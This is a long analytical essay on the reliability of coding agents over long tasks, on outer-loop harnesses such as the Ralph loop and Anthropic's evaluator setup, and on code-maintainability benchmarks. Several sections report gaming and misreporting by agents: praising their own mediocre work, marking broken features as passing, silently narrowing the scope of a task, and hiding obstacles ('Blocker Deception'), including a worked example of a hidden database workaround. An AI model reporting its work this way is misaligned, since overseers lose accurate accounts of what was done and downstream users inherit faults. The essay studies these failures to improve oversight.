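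But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord noted in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and GPT-5 has a half-life of 35 minutes on the hard ones and 22 hours on the easy ones. It would complete 61% of hard 25-minute tasks and 99% of easy ones, an average of 80%. For 137-minute tasks, the rates would be 7% and 93%, an average of 50%. Those two task lengths are GPT-5's published 80% and 50% horizons, yet the failure rate in this example stays constant within each task. It appears to fall only because nearly all the long tasks that GPT-5 completes are easy ones.

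Two kinds of task can't reproduce METR's whole curve, but Zhao proves that a suitable spread of difficulties can if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain all of the gap between GPT-5's two horizons. We can't tell from a success curve alone whether they do, because constant, falling and rising failure rates can all produce the same curve.

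Repeated runs also test whether each task has its own constant failure rate. If it does, two runs of the same task are as risky as one run of a task twice as long. On tasks at its 137-minute horizon, GPT-5 should then succeed twice in a row about as often as it succeeds once on 274-minute tasks, which is 36% on METR's curve. METR found that tasks near this horizon split into thirds: those GPT-5 solves consistently, those it fails consistently, and those with mixed results. If GPT-5 solves the mixed third half the time, this split gives about 42% instead (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4).

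The tasks near GPT-5's horizon therefore seem to vary in difficulty even more than constant failure rates require. Among tasks of the same difficulty, the chance of success falls faster with length than a half-life predicts. This is a rough calculation from three rounded shares, but Zhao's analysis of METR's individual runs supports the same conclusion. Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis method, no confidence interval contained only falling failure rates.

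The evidence that the rate rises is weaker. Zhao found a rising rate for all five leading models in the main analyses of the original suite, and for nine of ten on the enlarged suite. But when Zhao limited the enlarged suite to tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten showed a rising rate. The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

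For someone who needs high reliability, the choice of curve matters more than its interpretation. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, each fitting better for seven models. But Ord points out that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

### Counting the steps directly

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the rⁿ model on artificial tasks with a known number of steps. Nine models attempted four kinds of task:

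- Ledger: keep track of several account balances through a series of transactions.
- Refchain: follow one variable through a series of assignments, ignoring distractions.
- Cipher: apply a series of edits to a short piece of text.
- ToolQA: follow a hidden chain by calling a tool to find each next link.

Success fell geometrically, as rⁿ predicts, in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the model stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. Results at shorter lengths gave little warning of this. On ToolQA, the rate at 8 steps should predict the rate at 16, because doubling the steps squares the chance of success:

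| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

The percentages seem to be based on about 15 runs, so small differences mean little, but Qwen's drop is far too large to be chance.

Larger models were generally more reliable per step, though size explained only about an eighth of the variation (a correlation of 0.36). The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. Scores fell fastest on Cipher, where one wrong edit spoils all later text, and slowest on Refchain. No model was perfectly reliable on any task that was at all difficult for it.

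Mittal gives the average reliability per step as 0.61 and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. Those projections don't follow from the average, since 0.61⁸ is about 2%. They may be averages of separate curves, with a few nearly perfect combinations accounting for most of the successes at 100 steps. If so, they are a poor guide to how any one model would perform. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the study is more useful for showing how success declines as steps are added than for the success rates themselves.

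#### More steps or more text

A longer run has both more steps and more text in the context window. Mittal separated the two by giving the models the same Ledger, Refchain and Cipher tasks in three ways. The normal version gave one instruction per turn and kept the whole conversation. The compressed version had the same number of turns but cut the older conversation and carried forward a running state. The third version put all the instructions in one message.

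Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 with the normal version, 0.67 with a single message, and 0.50 with compression, which made the decline steeper. The single-message result was statistically indistinguishable from the normal one, though success was lower from the start. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline.

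The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Compression shortened the text but also removed earlier work the model may have needed. The runs had at most 32 steps, so their conversations were probably too short to show the loss of recall that affects much longer ones. The result is a good reason not to cut an agent's history carelessly, even when the context window has space left.

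Average accuracy per step also fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, whereas the rⁿ model assumes it stays constant. Some of this fall may come from earlier errors carrying forward, because an agent that keeps adding to a wrong balance will give wrong balances from then on, even if its later arithmetic is correct.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues removed that automatic effect by judging each step separately from the ones before it. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and had to add that number to a running total. If the model's total is 50 when it should be 40, and the next word is "apple", worth 7, an answer of 57 counts as a correct step.

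The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, because the researchers supply the words in order and include the dictionary in the prompt. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Within 15 turns, however, even Qwen3 32B, the best of the first group tested, had the correct total less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though both could do a single step. Failing a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't understand it.

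Accuracy on individual steps fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers in the history increased, which showed that seeing their own mistakes led models to make more.

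Over 100 turns, length had almost no effect on very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but earlier errors still made new ones more likely. This is probably because models are trained to continue a text in the way that best fits what came before, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

Models that reason before they answer did not become less accurate after making mistakes. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely text. Their reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history helped models that do not reason first, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

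Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed about six words at most. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the rⁿ formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 one in 1,900. These rates don't carry over to coding, because a step in a software project is much harder than adding a two-digit number.

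#### The same steps in a longer job

Newer work finds that reasoning models can still make more mistakes on the same early steps when a task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of 24 and 48 small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The first 24 calculations were the same in both chains. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain (87%), but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one (72%).

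The model's own earlier mistakes can't explain the difference. In a second experiment, Zhao looked at runs that had been correct up to step 18. The model failed within the next six steps in 1.8% of runs of the short version and 13.4% of runs of the long one. Most of the extra failures came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the job had 96 steps.

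This contradicts the assumption behind the reanalysis of METR's data, at least for these calculations. If longer software tasks are also harder at the start, for example because the agent has more files to search, then success would fall faster than a half-life predicts even if the agent did not get worse as it worked. METR's pass-or-fail results can't distinguish the two explanations. Zhao suggests recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point along the way.

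Zhao also gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new job, starting from the correct result of step 24, and its failure rate returned to that of a short job. An agent could also benefit from a fresh start partway through a task, but only if the result it starts from has been verified.

### When an agent repairs its mistakes

The rⁿ model assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, which is rarely true of software. An agent that opens the wrong file can open another, and one that breaks a function can run the tests, read the error and fix it. People also rely on correcting their mistakes. METR (2026) cites research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. Without corrections, a person would complete 100 such tasks in a row only 37% to 61% of the time. Ord suggests that people's success rates may fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer because people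 are better at correcting mistakes, though a mixture of stronger and weaker people would have the same effect.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, tests catch 90% of the mistakes, and the agent repairs every one that they catch. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error:

0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.001

If tests catch 90% of mistakes, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693. This has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. Catching 95% of mistakes would double the 693 steps.

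The timing of the tests also matters. Suppose a failed test makes the agent redo everything since the last test, each new attempt is independent, and correct work never fails a test.

| When the tests run | Final result is correct | Average steps used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 100 |
| Once, after 100 steps | 85% | 233 |
| After every 10 steps | 90% | 109 |

An agent that runs tests every ten steps loses at most ten steps of work when a test fails, and it can fix mistakes before later code depends on them. In practice the gain will often be smaller than this suggests, because many short pieces of a program can't be tested alone, and an agent that fails once is more likely than average to fail again.

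Tests also miss some kinds of mistakes more often than others. If an agent misunderstands the request, the tests it writes will probably contain the same misunderstanding. For example, rerunning tests that don't cover the turn of the minute will never expose the flaw in the rate limiter. If tests miss all mistakes of this kind, which make up a fifth of the total, and catch 90% of the others, 0.28% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success over 100 steps falls from 90% to 76%. The result would be the same if tests caught 90% of all mistakes but one repair in five failed.

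Whether agents repair their errors depends on the model and the task. Mittal's agents rarely recovered after a first error, but most of their tasks gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Coding agents get error messages, so the low recovery rate probably doesn't apply to them.

METR counts a task as a success even if the agent made mistakes, as long as it fixed the ones that mattered. If a one-hour task takes 20 tool calls, GPT-5's predicted success rate of 66% implies that about 2% of its calls leave an unfixed error that makes the task fail. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a predicted success rate of 81%, the figure is about 1%. The rate of such errors would have halved in six months, but success rates alone can't show whether the newer model made fewer mistakes or fixed more of them.

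## The loop around the model: the Ralph loop and Anthropic's harness

In Zhao's experiment, a fresh start partway through a long calculation restored a model's accuracy. Some developers apply the same idea to software by putting a second loop around the agent's usual loop of tool calls and results. The outer loop ends the agent's session after one piece of work and starts a new session from the files the agent left behind. Those files may contain mistakes, so such harnesses depend on tests, written plans and rules for deciding when the job is finished.

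### One iteration of the Ralph loop

The programmer Geoffrey Huntley published the simplest version in July 2025, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, and named it after a character in *The Simpsons*. The loop is a single line of shell script that sends the same instruction file to Claude Code, waits for the agent to stop, and repeats forever. Huntley used it to build Cursed, a programming language with slang keywords, such as "slay" for defining a function.

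Suppose that Cursed still has no function for sorting lists. An iteration that adds one would go like this:

1. The script starts an agent with an empty context window. The instructions direct it to the project's specifications and to a list of unfinished work, fix_plan.md.
2. The agent chooses the item it judges most important, in this case the sorting function.
3. It searches the code to check that the function doesn't already exist. Searches sometimes miss existing code, and agents then write the same thing twice.
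4. It writes the function and a test, with a comment explaining why the test matters, because later agents will not have its reasoning.
5. It runs the tests for that part of the code and repairs what fails.
6. Once the tests pass, it updates the list, adds any other bugs it noticed, and commits the change, which saves it in the project's version history.
7. The agent stops, and the script starts another with the same instructions.

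Huntley insists on one item per iteration because results get worse as the context window fills, and he counts on only about 170,000 usable tokens in it. To save space there, the main agent can use hundreds of subagents to search and write files. Only one subagent may build and test the program, since hundreds of simultaneous builds would interfere with each other. Huntley relaxes the one-item rule as a project matures, and the published instructions for Cursed ask for ten items at a time.

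The loop relies on tools that can automatically reject bad code, such as compilers, type checkers and security scanners. Stricter checks catch more mistakes but can take longer, which leaves time for fewer iterations. Huntley chose Rust for its strict compiler and accepted the slow builds.

### What the Ralph loop has produced

After three months, Huntley announced in *i ran Claude in a loop for three months* that Cursed had a working compiler that could produce programs for Mac, Linux and Windows. Much of the standard library was incomplete, and the code editor extensions were half finished.

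Cursed shows that a loop can build a large program, but it gives no success rate. Huntley also supervised the agents, watching their output for bad habits, rewriting the instructions and throwing away the to-do list several times. The specifications gave one keyword two conflicting meanings, which wasted a lot of work before Huntley noticed the mistake a month into the project. Huntley expects the technique to get a new project about 90% done, but thinks it requires an experienced engineer and would not use it on existing code.

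Others have tried it on existing code anyway. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* describes a six-hour loop in August 2025 that planned and carried out a restructuring of a web application. That month, teams at a hackathon left Claude Code running in loops overnight and had six code repositories by morning. These accounts don't show how much of the code worked. When asked at a talk that October whether they recommended the technique, the speaker said "I believe you should try everything", according to HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*.

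### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a more structured harness. The article compares an agent's sessions to the shifts of engineers who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. An "initializer" agent sets up the project in the first session. In every later session, a "coding" agent adds to the project and leaves the files ready for the next session. The two agents differ only in their first prompt.

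Each part of the harness is a remedy for a failure that Anthropic had seen, and Huntley's loop has a rough equivalent for each.

| Failure | Anthropic's remedy | Huntley's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to build everything at once and runs out of context halfway | One feature per session | One item per iteration |
| A later agent sees a lot of finished work and declares the whole project done | A list of all features, each marked as passing or not | fix_plan.md |
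| A new agent does not know what happened before or how to run the program | A progress file, version history and a startup script | fix_plan.md, version history and a file of build instructions |
| The agent marks a feature as done without trying it | Tests in a web browser, as a user would do them | Tests of the changed code before each commit |

The initializer has to turn a request that may be as short as "build a Slack clone" (an example from AI Engineer, 2026) into a list of separate features that someone can check. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, puts the number of features at more than 200. An agent that opens a half-built program may not notice that anything is missing, but it can see from the list that, say, 80 features don't yet pass.

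Coding agents are allowed to change only the field in the feature list that records whether a feature passes. This prevents an agent from finishing the project by deleting difficult features from the list, but the agent can still mark a broken feature as passing. If this happened to 2% of 200 features, the finished program would have four broken features, and later agents would skip them because the list shows them as done.

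A person can check each feature before the next agent relies on it. Apache's *spec-loop*, a Ralph-style loop with people in control, turns each work item into its own pull request. Reviewing each one keeps bad changes out of the main code but limits the loop to the reviewer's pace.

### A separate evaluator

In 2026, Anthropic described a successor to this harness in which a second agent checks the work. Agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own code.

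The new harness has three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It leaves out technical detail because an early mistake in it would spread through the whole project. The generator writes the program one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what counts as done. The evaluator later clicks through the running program as a user would and scores it on several criteria. If any score falls below its threshold, the generator gets a list of faults and has to continue.

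Anthropic tested this harness against a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't work because the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, with flaws such as a wall too high to jump over. Its planner had specified 16 features, and its evaluator had 27 checks for the level editor alone.

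The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. For the same money, Anthropic could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best result, and at least one run might have had working controls. Anthropic ran each setup only once, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator and how much from the larger budget.

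The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it found real faults but judged them unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then it missed bugs in features that took many clicks to reach.

### Fresh context or one long session

A fresh agent's only record of earlier work is what the files contain. If one agent tries a database, finds it too slow and doesn't write this down, the next may try it again. If the harness instead compacts the conversation into a summary, the summary might include that fact, but it might also carry over earlier misunderstandings.

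Anthropic found another problem with compaction in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rushed to finish as it neared what it estimated to be its context limit, a habit engineers call "context anxiety". Summarising the conversation did not stop this behaviour. Anthropic fixed it by starting a fresh agent, which used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complicated.

Practitioners disagree about which approach is better. Huntley, in *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, recommends avoiding compaction. *Building an internal agent* describes a company's agent whose compaction works well enough that its developer expects not to change it for a long time. But most of that agent's jobs don't need a large context, so they are a weak test of compaction.

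The studies covered earlier tend to favour fresh starts, but they don't settle the question. Mittal's and Zhao's tasks did not involve writing software, and the SWE-Marathon runs that needed a summary may already have been going badly. A better test would run one model on the same software projects both ways, many times, with equal budgets.

Cost used to favour fresh sessions more than it does now. Suppose a job takes 100 calls, each call adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, and the specifications add another 20,000. In one long session, the last call sends 220,000 tokens. The job could instead be split into ten fresh sessions of 15 calls, with five calls in each spent reading the plan and checking that the program runs. New input costs $10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while cached input, the repeated part of the prompt, costs $1 and $0.40 respectively (Willison,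 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

| | One session of 100 calls | Ten sessions of 15 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens sent | 12.1 million | 5.4 million |
| Input cost, GPT-6 Astra | $14.08 | $9.90 |
| Input cost, GPT-6.2 Astra | $6.51 | $5.96 |

Cheaper caching helps the long session most because nearly all of its text is repeated. With the older model, the fresh sessions would have cost 30% less than the long one, but with the newer model they cost only 8% less. These figures exclude the text that the model writes, and the fresh sessions need 50 more calls, which could cancel the remaining saving.

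### Who decides that the work is finished

In an outer loop, ending a session is separate from ending the whole job. In Huntley's loop, the agent ends its own session, but only a person can end the job. An agent that stops too early therefore does little harm, because another starts at once, but the loop also continues after the useful work has run out. Huntley found that agents eventually emptied the list or went completely off track. He then started a separate planning loop to compare the code with the specifications and write a new list.

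If the agent decides when the whole job is done, the result depends on how it interprets the request. A developer writing for AI Hero wanted tests for every command in a project. After three iterations the agent reported that it had finished "all user-facing commands". It had decided that commands labelled internal didn't count, although the developer used them, and had excluded them from test coverage. The developer recommends naming the files to cover and the exact condition for stopping. With a feature list, a person can also mark an item as failing again, add a note and let the loop continue.

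Agents in loops also tend to overstate how finished their work is. *Ralph Orchestrator* (2026) describes using a simple loop to build a tool for running such loops. After a few hours, the loop had produced a usable tool and a website that overemphasized that the tool was "production ready" and gave questionable instructions for using it.

Tests make a better stopping rule than the agent's opinion, but only if they check what the user cares about. When Anthropic later used its harness to build a music production program, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A test that clicks the button and checks that it lights up would pass. To catch the fault, a test has to play a sound, record it and confirm that the saved file isn't silent. Huntley had a similar problem with placeholder code, which compiled but didn't do the job. Forbidding it in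 capital letters did not always work, so Huntley also ran agents that searched for placeholders and added them to the list.

More iterations don't always produce a better result, even with an evaluator. When Anthropic tested web page designs over 5 to 15 rounds, the scores rose and then levelled off, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. Saving every version lets a person go back to the best one.

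Both kinds of stopping error persist in the newest models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believes some testers missed last-minute improvements, though it accepts that the experience of using the models could be better. The complaints are anecdotes and don't show how often either error happens.

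### Repeated fixes and spending limits

A fresh agent can waste money repeating a failed fix that an agent with a long memory might avoid. Suppose a test fails because the program needs a newer version of a library. The first agent rewrites a function, the test still fails, and the session ends. If nobody recorded the attempt, the second agent may well rewrite the same function. Huntley's instructions tell agents to write their findings in fix_plan.md, but this helps only if the agent recognises that its fix failed and says so.

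Failed work can also make the next attempt harder. Huntley's instructions tell the agent to commit when the tests pass but not to discard its changes when they fail, so the next agent may start from broken code. Huntley warns users that some mornings the program won't compile. They then have to choose between returning to the last good commit and writing new instructions to rescue the work. Once, the compiler errors filled Claude's context window, and Huntley gave them to Google's Gemini to turn into a plan.

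Limiting the number of attempts limits the money spent on failures. Suppose each attempt costs $5. The agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt for half the items on a list, and can never do the other half.

| Attempts allowed per item | Possible items finished | Wasted on each impossible item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $15 |
| 5 | 96.9% | $25 |
| 10 | 99.9% | $50 |

After three failures, a fourth attempt has less than a 6% chance of succeeding, so it would usually be better to record what went wrong and move on to the next item.

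The limits in common use are cruder. AI Hero's script takes a maximum number of iterations for the whole loop, and *Building an internal agent* caps the number of tool calls. These limits protect the budget, but they don't stop one item from using all of it. If each new agent chooses the most important unfinished item, and that item is impossible, the loop can work on it all night and never reach twenty easy ones. A limit can also interrupt an agent in the middle of an edit. The harness then needs to restore the last good commit and report that it ran out of budget, so that nobody assumes the work is finished.

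### Reports that leave out obstacles

All these rules depend on what agents write about their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI found in two tests that its newest models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

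Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline omits what it is being compared with. A doubling is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. In an overnight loop of 40 iterations, if the share of iterations that hide an obstacle rose from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one hidden obstacle would rise from 33% to 55%. Few users would notice a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%.

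A person in an ordinary session may spot the omission within minutes, but in an unattended loop the next agent takes the report as fact. In the rate-limiting job, for example, the agent might be unable to reach the shared database, put the counter in local memory so that the tests pass, and report only that rate limiting works. The next agent could use that counter to bill customers, and a third could build a usage page from the bills. All three features would pass their tests on a single machine. On four machines, each counter would record only part of a customer's requests, so the bills would be wrong and the engineer would have to trace the error back through three sets of changes. If the first agent had reported that it couldn't reach the database, the engineer could have given it access.

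An agent can also ask for help before it chooses a workaround. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can ask the user a question and meanwhile do work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't answer, OpenAI wants the agent to make a sensible assumption where appropriate and to wait where it needs the user's input. Overnight, waiting can leave part of the job undone until morning, and an assumption is safe only if the agent writes it down where the engineer will see it.

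### What newer models have made unnecessary

Anthropic has removed parts of its harness as its models improved, starting with the fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked Sonnet 4.5's tendency to hurry near the context limit, so Anthropic ran it in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to show that a harness's assumptions about a model can later stop being true.

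With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into separate features, each with its own agreement and evaluation. The engineer's first attempt to simplify the harness removed too much at once, which made the results worse and made it hard to tell which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. In the simplified harness, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours in one session to build the music program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

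Anthropic kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced a program with fewer features. It also kept the evaluator, but had it check the program after the generator had finished building instead of after each feature. On the music program, the evaluator found in its first check that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in its second it found the silent record button. Anthropic considers the evaluator worth its cost only for work at the edge of what the model can do alone. Opus 4.6 no longer needed it for easier jobs.

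These decisions are based on one engineer's interpretation of a few runs. If removing a part raised the failure rate from 10% to 20%, a single trial without it would still have an 80% chance of succeeding, and a success would make the part look unnecessary. Copying the simplified harness for another company's model adds a further risk, because AutoLab showed that the best harness for one model can work poorly with another.

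Some parts of a harness, such as version history and spending limits, don't depend on a weakness in a particular model. They reduce the damage from a failure, so they remain useful as long as agents sometimes fail. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working loop in an evening from a short script and a task file, and that most of what Anthropic and Google have added makes such loops recoverable, secure and easy to monitor. A new model can also require an addition to the harness. For example, OpenAI had to tell GPT-6.2 in Codex to report what had blocked its work.

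## When the agent must extend its own earlier code

A final test shows whether a program works, but not how hard it will be to change. This matters in a loop because each iteration starts from code that earlier iterations wrote. Suppose an agent writes a tool that searches Python files and hardcodes the ".py" extension in the main function. The tool passes every test, but if the next request is to search JavaScript and C++ files too, the agent first has to restructure that function. MirrorCode can't measure this extra work because its agents build each program once, to a fixed specification.

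### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) divides each programming problem into three to eight stages. In the search tool problem, the second stage adds two languages, the third adds searches that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic fixes and the fifth adds three more languages. The agent sees each stage's specification only when it reaches that stage, and it has to extend its own code from the stage before. As in Huntley's loop, it starts each stage with an empty context window and only the files to work from. It can choose any internal design, and it never sees the tests.

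A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one. The first version of the benchmark had 20 problems with 93 stages, and none of the 11 models solved a whole problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most stages, at 17.2%. It passed the core tests, which cover only behaviour spelled out in the specification, in 53.8% of stages. Across all agents, the share of stages solved fell to 0.5% by the final stage, while the cost per stage nearly tripled. The current version has 36 problems and 196 stages. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 15 models in the paper's enlarged results, at 14.8%, and Opus 4.6 dropped to 9.7%.

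The scoring is so harsh that an agent which mishandles one unusual input in the first stage will fail every later stage too, unless it notices the bug without being told. Error-handling tests account for most of the decline, and scores on the core tests fell much less. A solve rate near zero at the end of a run is therefore weak evidence that the code had become hard to extend.

### Complicated and duplicated code

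Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their first measure, erosion, uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Each "if" or loop adds one.

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

A program might have ten 25-line functions of complexity 4 and one 100-line function of complexity 20. The small functions have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together, and the large one also has a mass of 200, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature inside the large function, raising it to 144 lines and complexity 30, erosion rises to 64%.

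The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as a chain of "if" statements where a built-in function would do.

Erosion rose in 80% of runs and verbosity in about 90%. The average number of functions with complexity above 10 grew from 4 to 37. In a digital circuit simulation problem, the main function that Opus 4.6 wrote grew from 84 lines to 1,099 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 29 to 285. Nine commands in that function repeat the same code for reading their options.

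Duplicated code often starts with one convenient copy. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* follows Claude Opus 4.5 through the same problem. In stage 3, the agent wrote a 65-line function to read numbers. When stage 4 introduced an "unknown" value, X, it copied the whole function and changed the copy to accept X. It added more than 4,500 lines over the remaining stages but never merged the two functions.

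Programs written by people were cleaner on average. In 48 maintained Python projects, erosion averaged 0.31 and verbosity 0.15, compared with 0.68 and 0.33 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in only about half of the human projects. In a larger sample of 473 human projects, it rose by 0.005 per step, compared with 0.026 for agents. These steps are not equivalent, because an agent's step is one stage of new features in a program started from scratch, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled versions, which may be months apart. People also did not solve the same problems as the agents, so Orlanski and colleagues use the human projects only as a rough reference.

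Asking for cleaner code improved the initial code but did not slow its decline. One set of instructions forbade oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks, and another required the agent to plan before writing. On GPT-5.4, the first set cut verbosity in the first stage by about a third, but erosion and verbosity then grew as fast as they did without those instructions. Success rates did not consistently improve, and GPT-5.4's runs cost 48% more.

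The unchanged success rates suggest that poor structure may not make agents fail. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and correlated only weakly with its cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). The circuit program, for example, still passed 553 of 557 tests in the last stage despite its 1,099-line main function.

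### One server through its stages

In another problem, which Orlanski traced test by test, the agent builds a server that runs commands sent to it over the web. A wrong decision about behaviour did more lasting harm there.

| Stage | What it adds | Opus 4.6, tests passed | GPT-5.3 Codex, tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running a command | 43 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| 2 | Returning the files a command creates | 56 of 58 | 56 of 58 |
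| 3 | Accepting file contents as structured data | 93 of 103 | 100 of 103 |
| 5 | Reusing saved results (after stage 4 added chains of commands) | 177 of 187 | 184 of 187 |
| 6 | Environments that persist between commands | 68 of 70 | 69 of 70 |

In stage 3, a request can include data for the server to write to a file in the right format. If the data for a .json file is a single value, such as a number, Codex's server converts it, but Opus 4.6's server rejects the request because of one check on the data's type. That check accounts for the seven-test gap, which was still there two stages later.

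The gap between the two servers did not widen, however. Between stages 3 and 5 the benchmark added 84 tests, and each server's total of passed tests rose by 84. The wrong check stayed in the program but did not break the new features. Orlanski nevertheless estimates that by stage 5, correcting it would mean reworking three stages of validation code, and that restarting from stage 2 would take less work.

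New work can also break old features. In a problem about scheduling backups, GPT-5.3 Codex made its program reject any job without a valid destination, as stage 3 required. Schedules from the earlier stages had no destination, so 28 old tests failed. Opus 4.6 kept the old schedules working but left out the new check. It passed 53 of 68 tests, compared with 18 for Codex.

A careful early decision can likewise help the agent later. In a problem about planning production in a video game, Opus 4.6 spent more than twice as much as any other agent on stage 2, where it set up exact arithmetic with fractions. It then passed every test in three stages in a row.

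### SWE-CI: keeping old features working

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents maintain existing software. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project, and the goal is to reach a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent, the architect, studies the tests that the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then runs the tests, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later release of the benchmark with 226 tasks.

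The score after each round measures how much of the gap between the old code and the later version the agents have closed. If the old code passes 100 tests and the later version passes 150, a program that passes 130 scores 0.6. A program that passes only 80 scores −0.2, because it passes a fifth fewer tests than the old code. The overall score averages all rounds and can give later ones more weight.

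A regression is a test that used to pass and now fails. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing one, and only two, both Claude Opus models, got through more than half. State of AI's *SWE-CI Benchmark* reports 76% for Opus 4.6. If every task took ten rounds, getting through 25% of tasks without a regression would mean a 13% chance of causing one in each round, and 76% would mean a chance of just under 3%. Stronger models also finish in fewer rounds, which gives them fewer chances to break anything.

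These rates probably overstate the problem for agents in ordinary use. The instructions forbid the programmer from running tests, while most coding agents can run the existing tests and fix what they broke before they stop. The rates also include regressions that the agents fix in the next round.

Within each company's line, every newer model had a higher overall score than the one before it, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. There is less evidence that regressions become more common as a run goes on. They did for 12 of the 20 models, but if there were no trend, about ten would still show a rise by chance.

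Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human version on the tasks that the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models followed formatting and naming conventions better than people did, but all 20 scored worse than people on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

### Messy code or inherited faults

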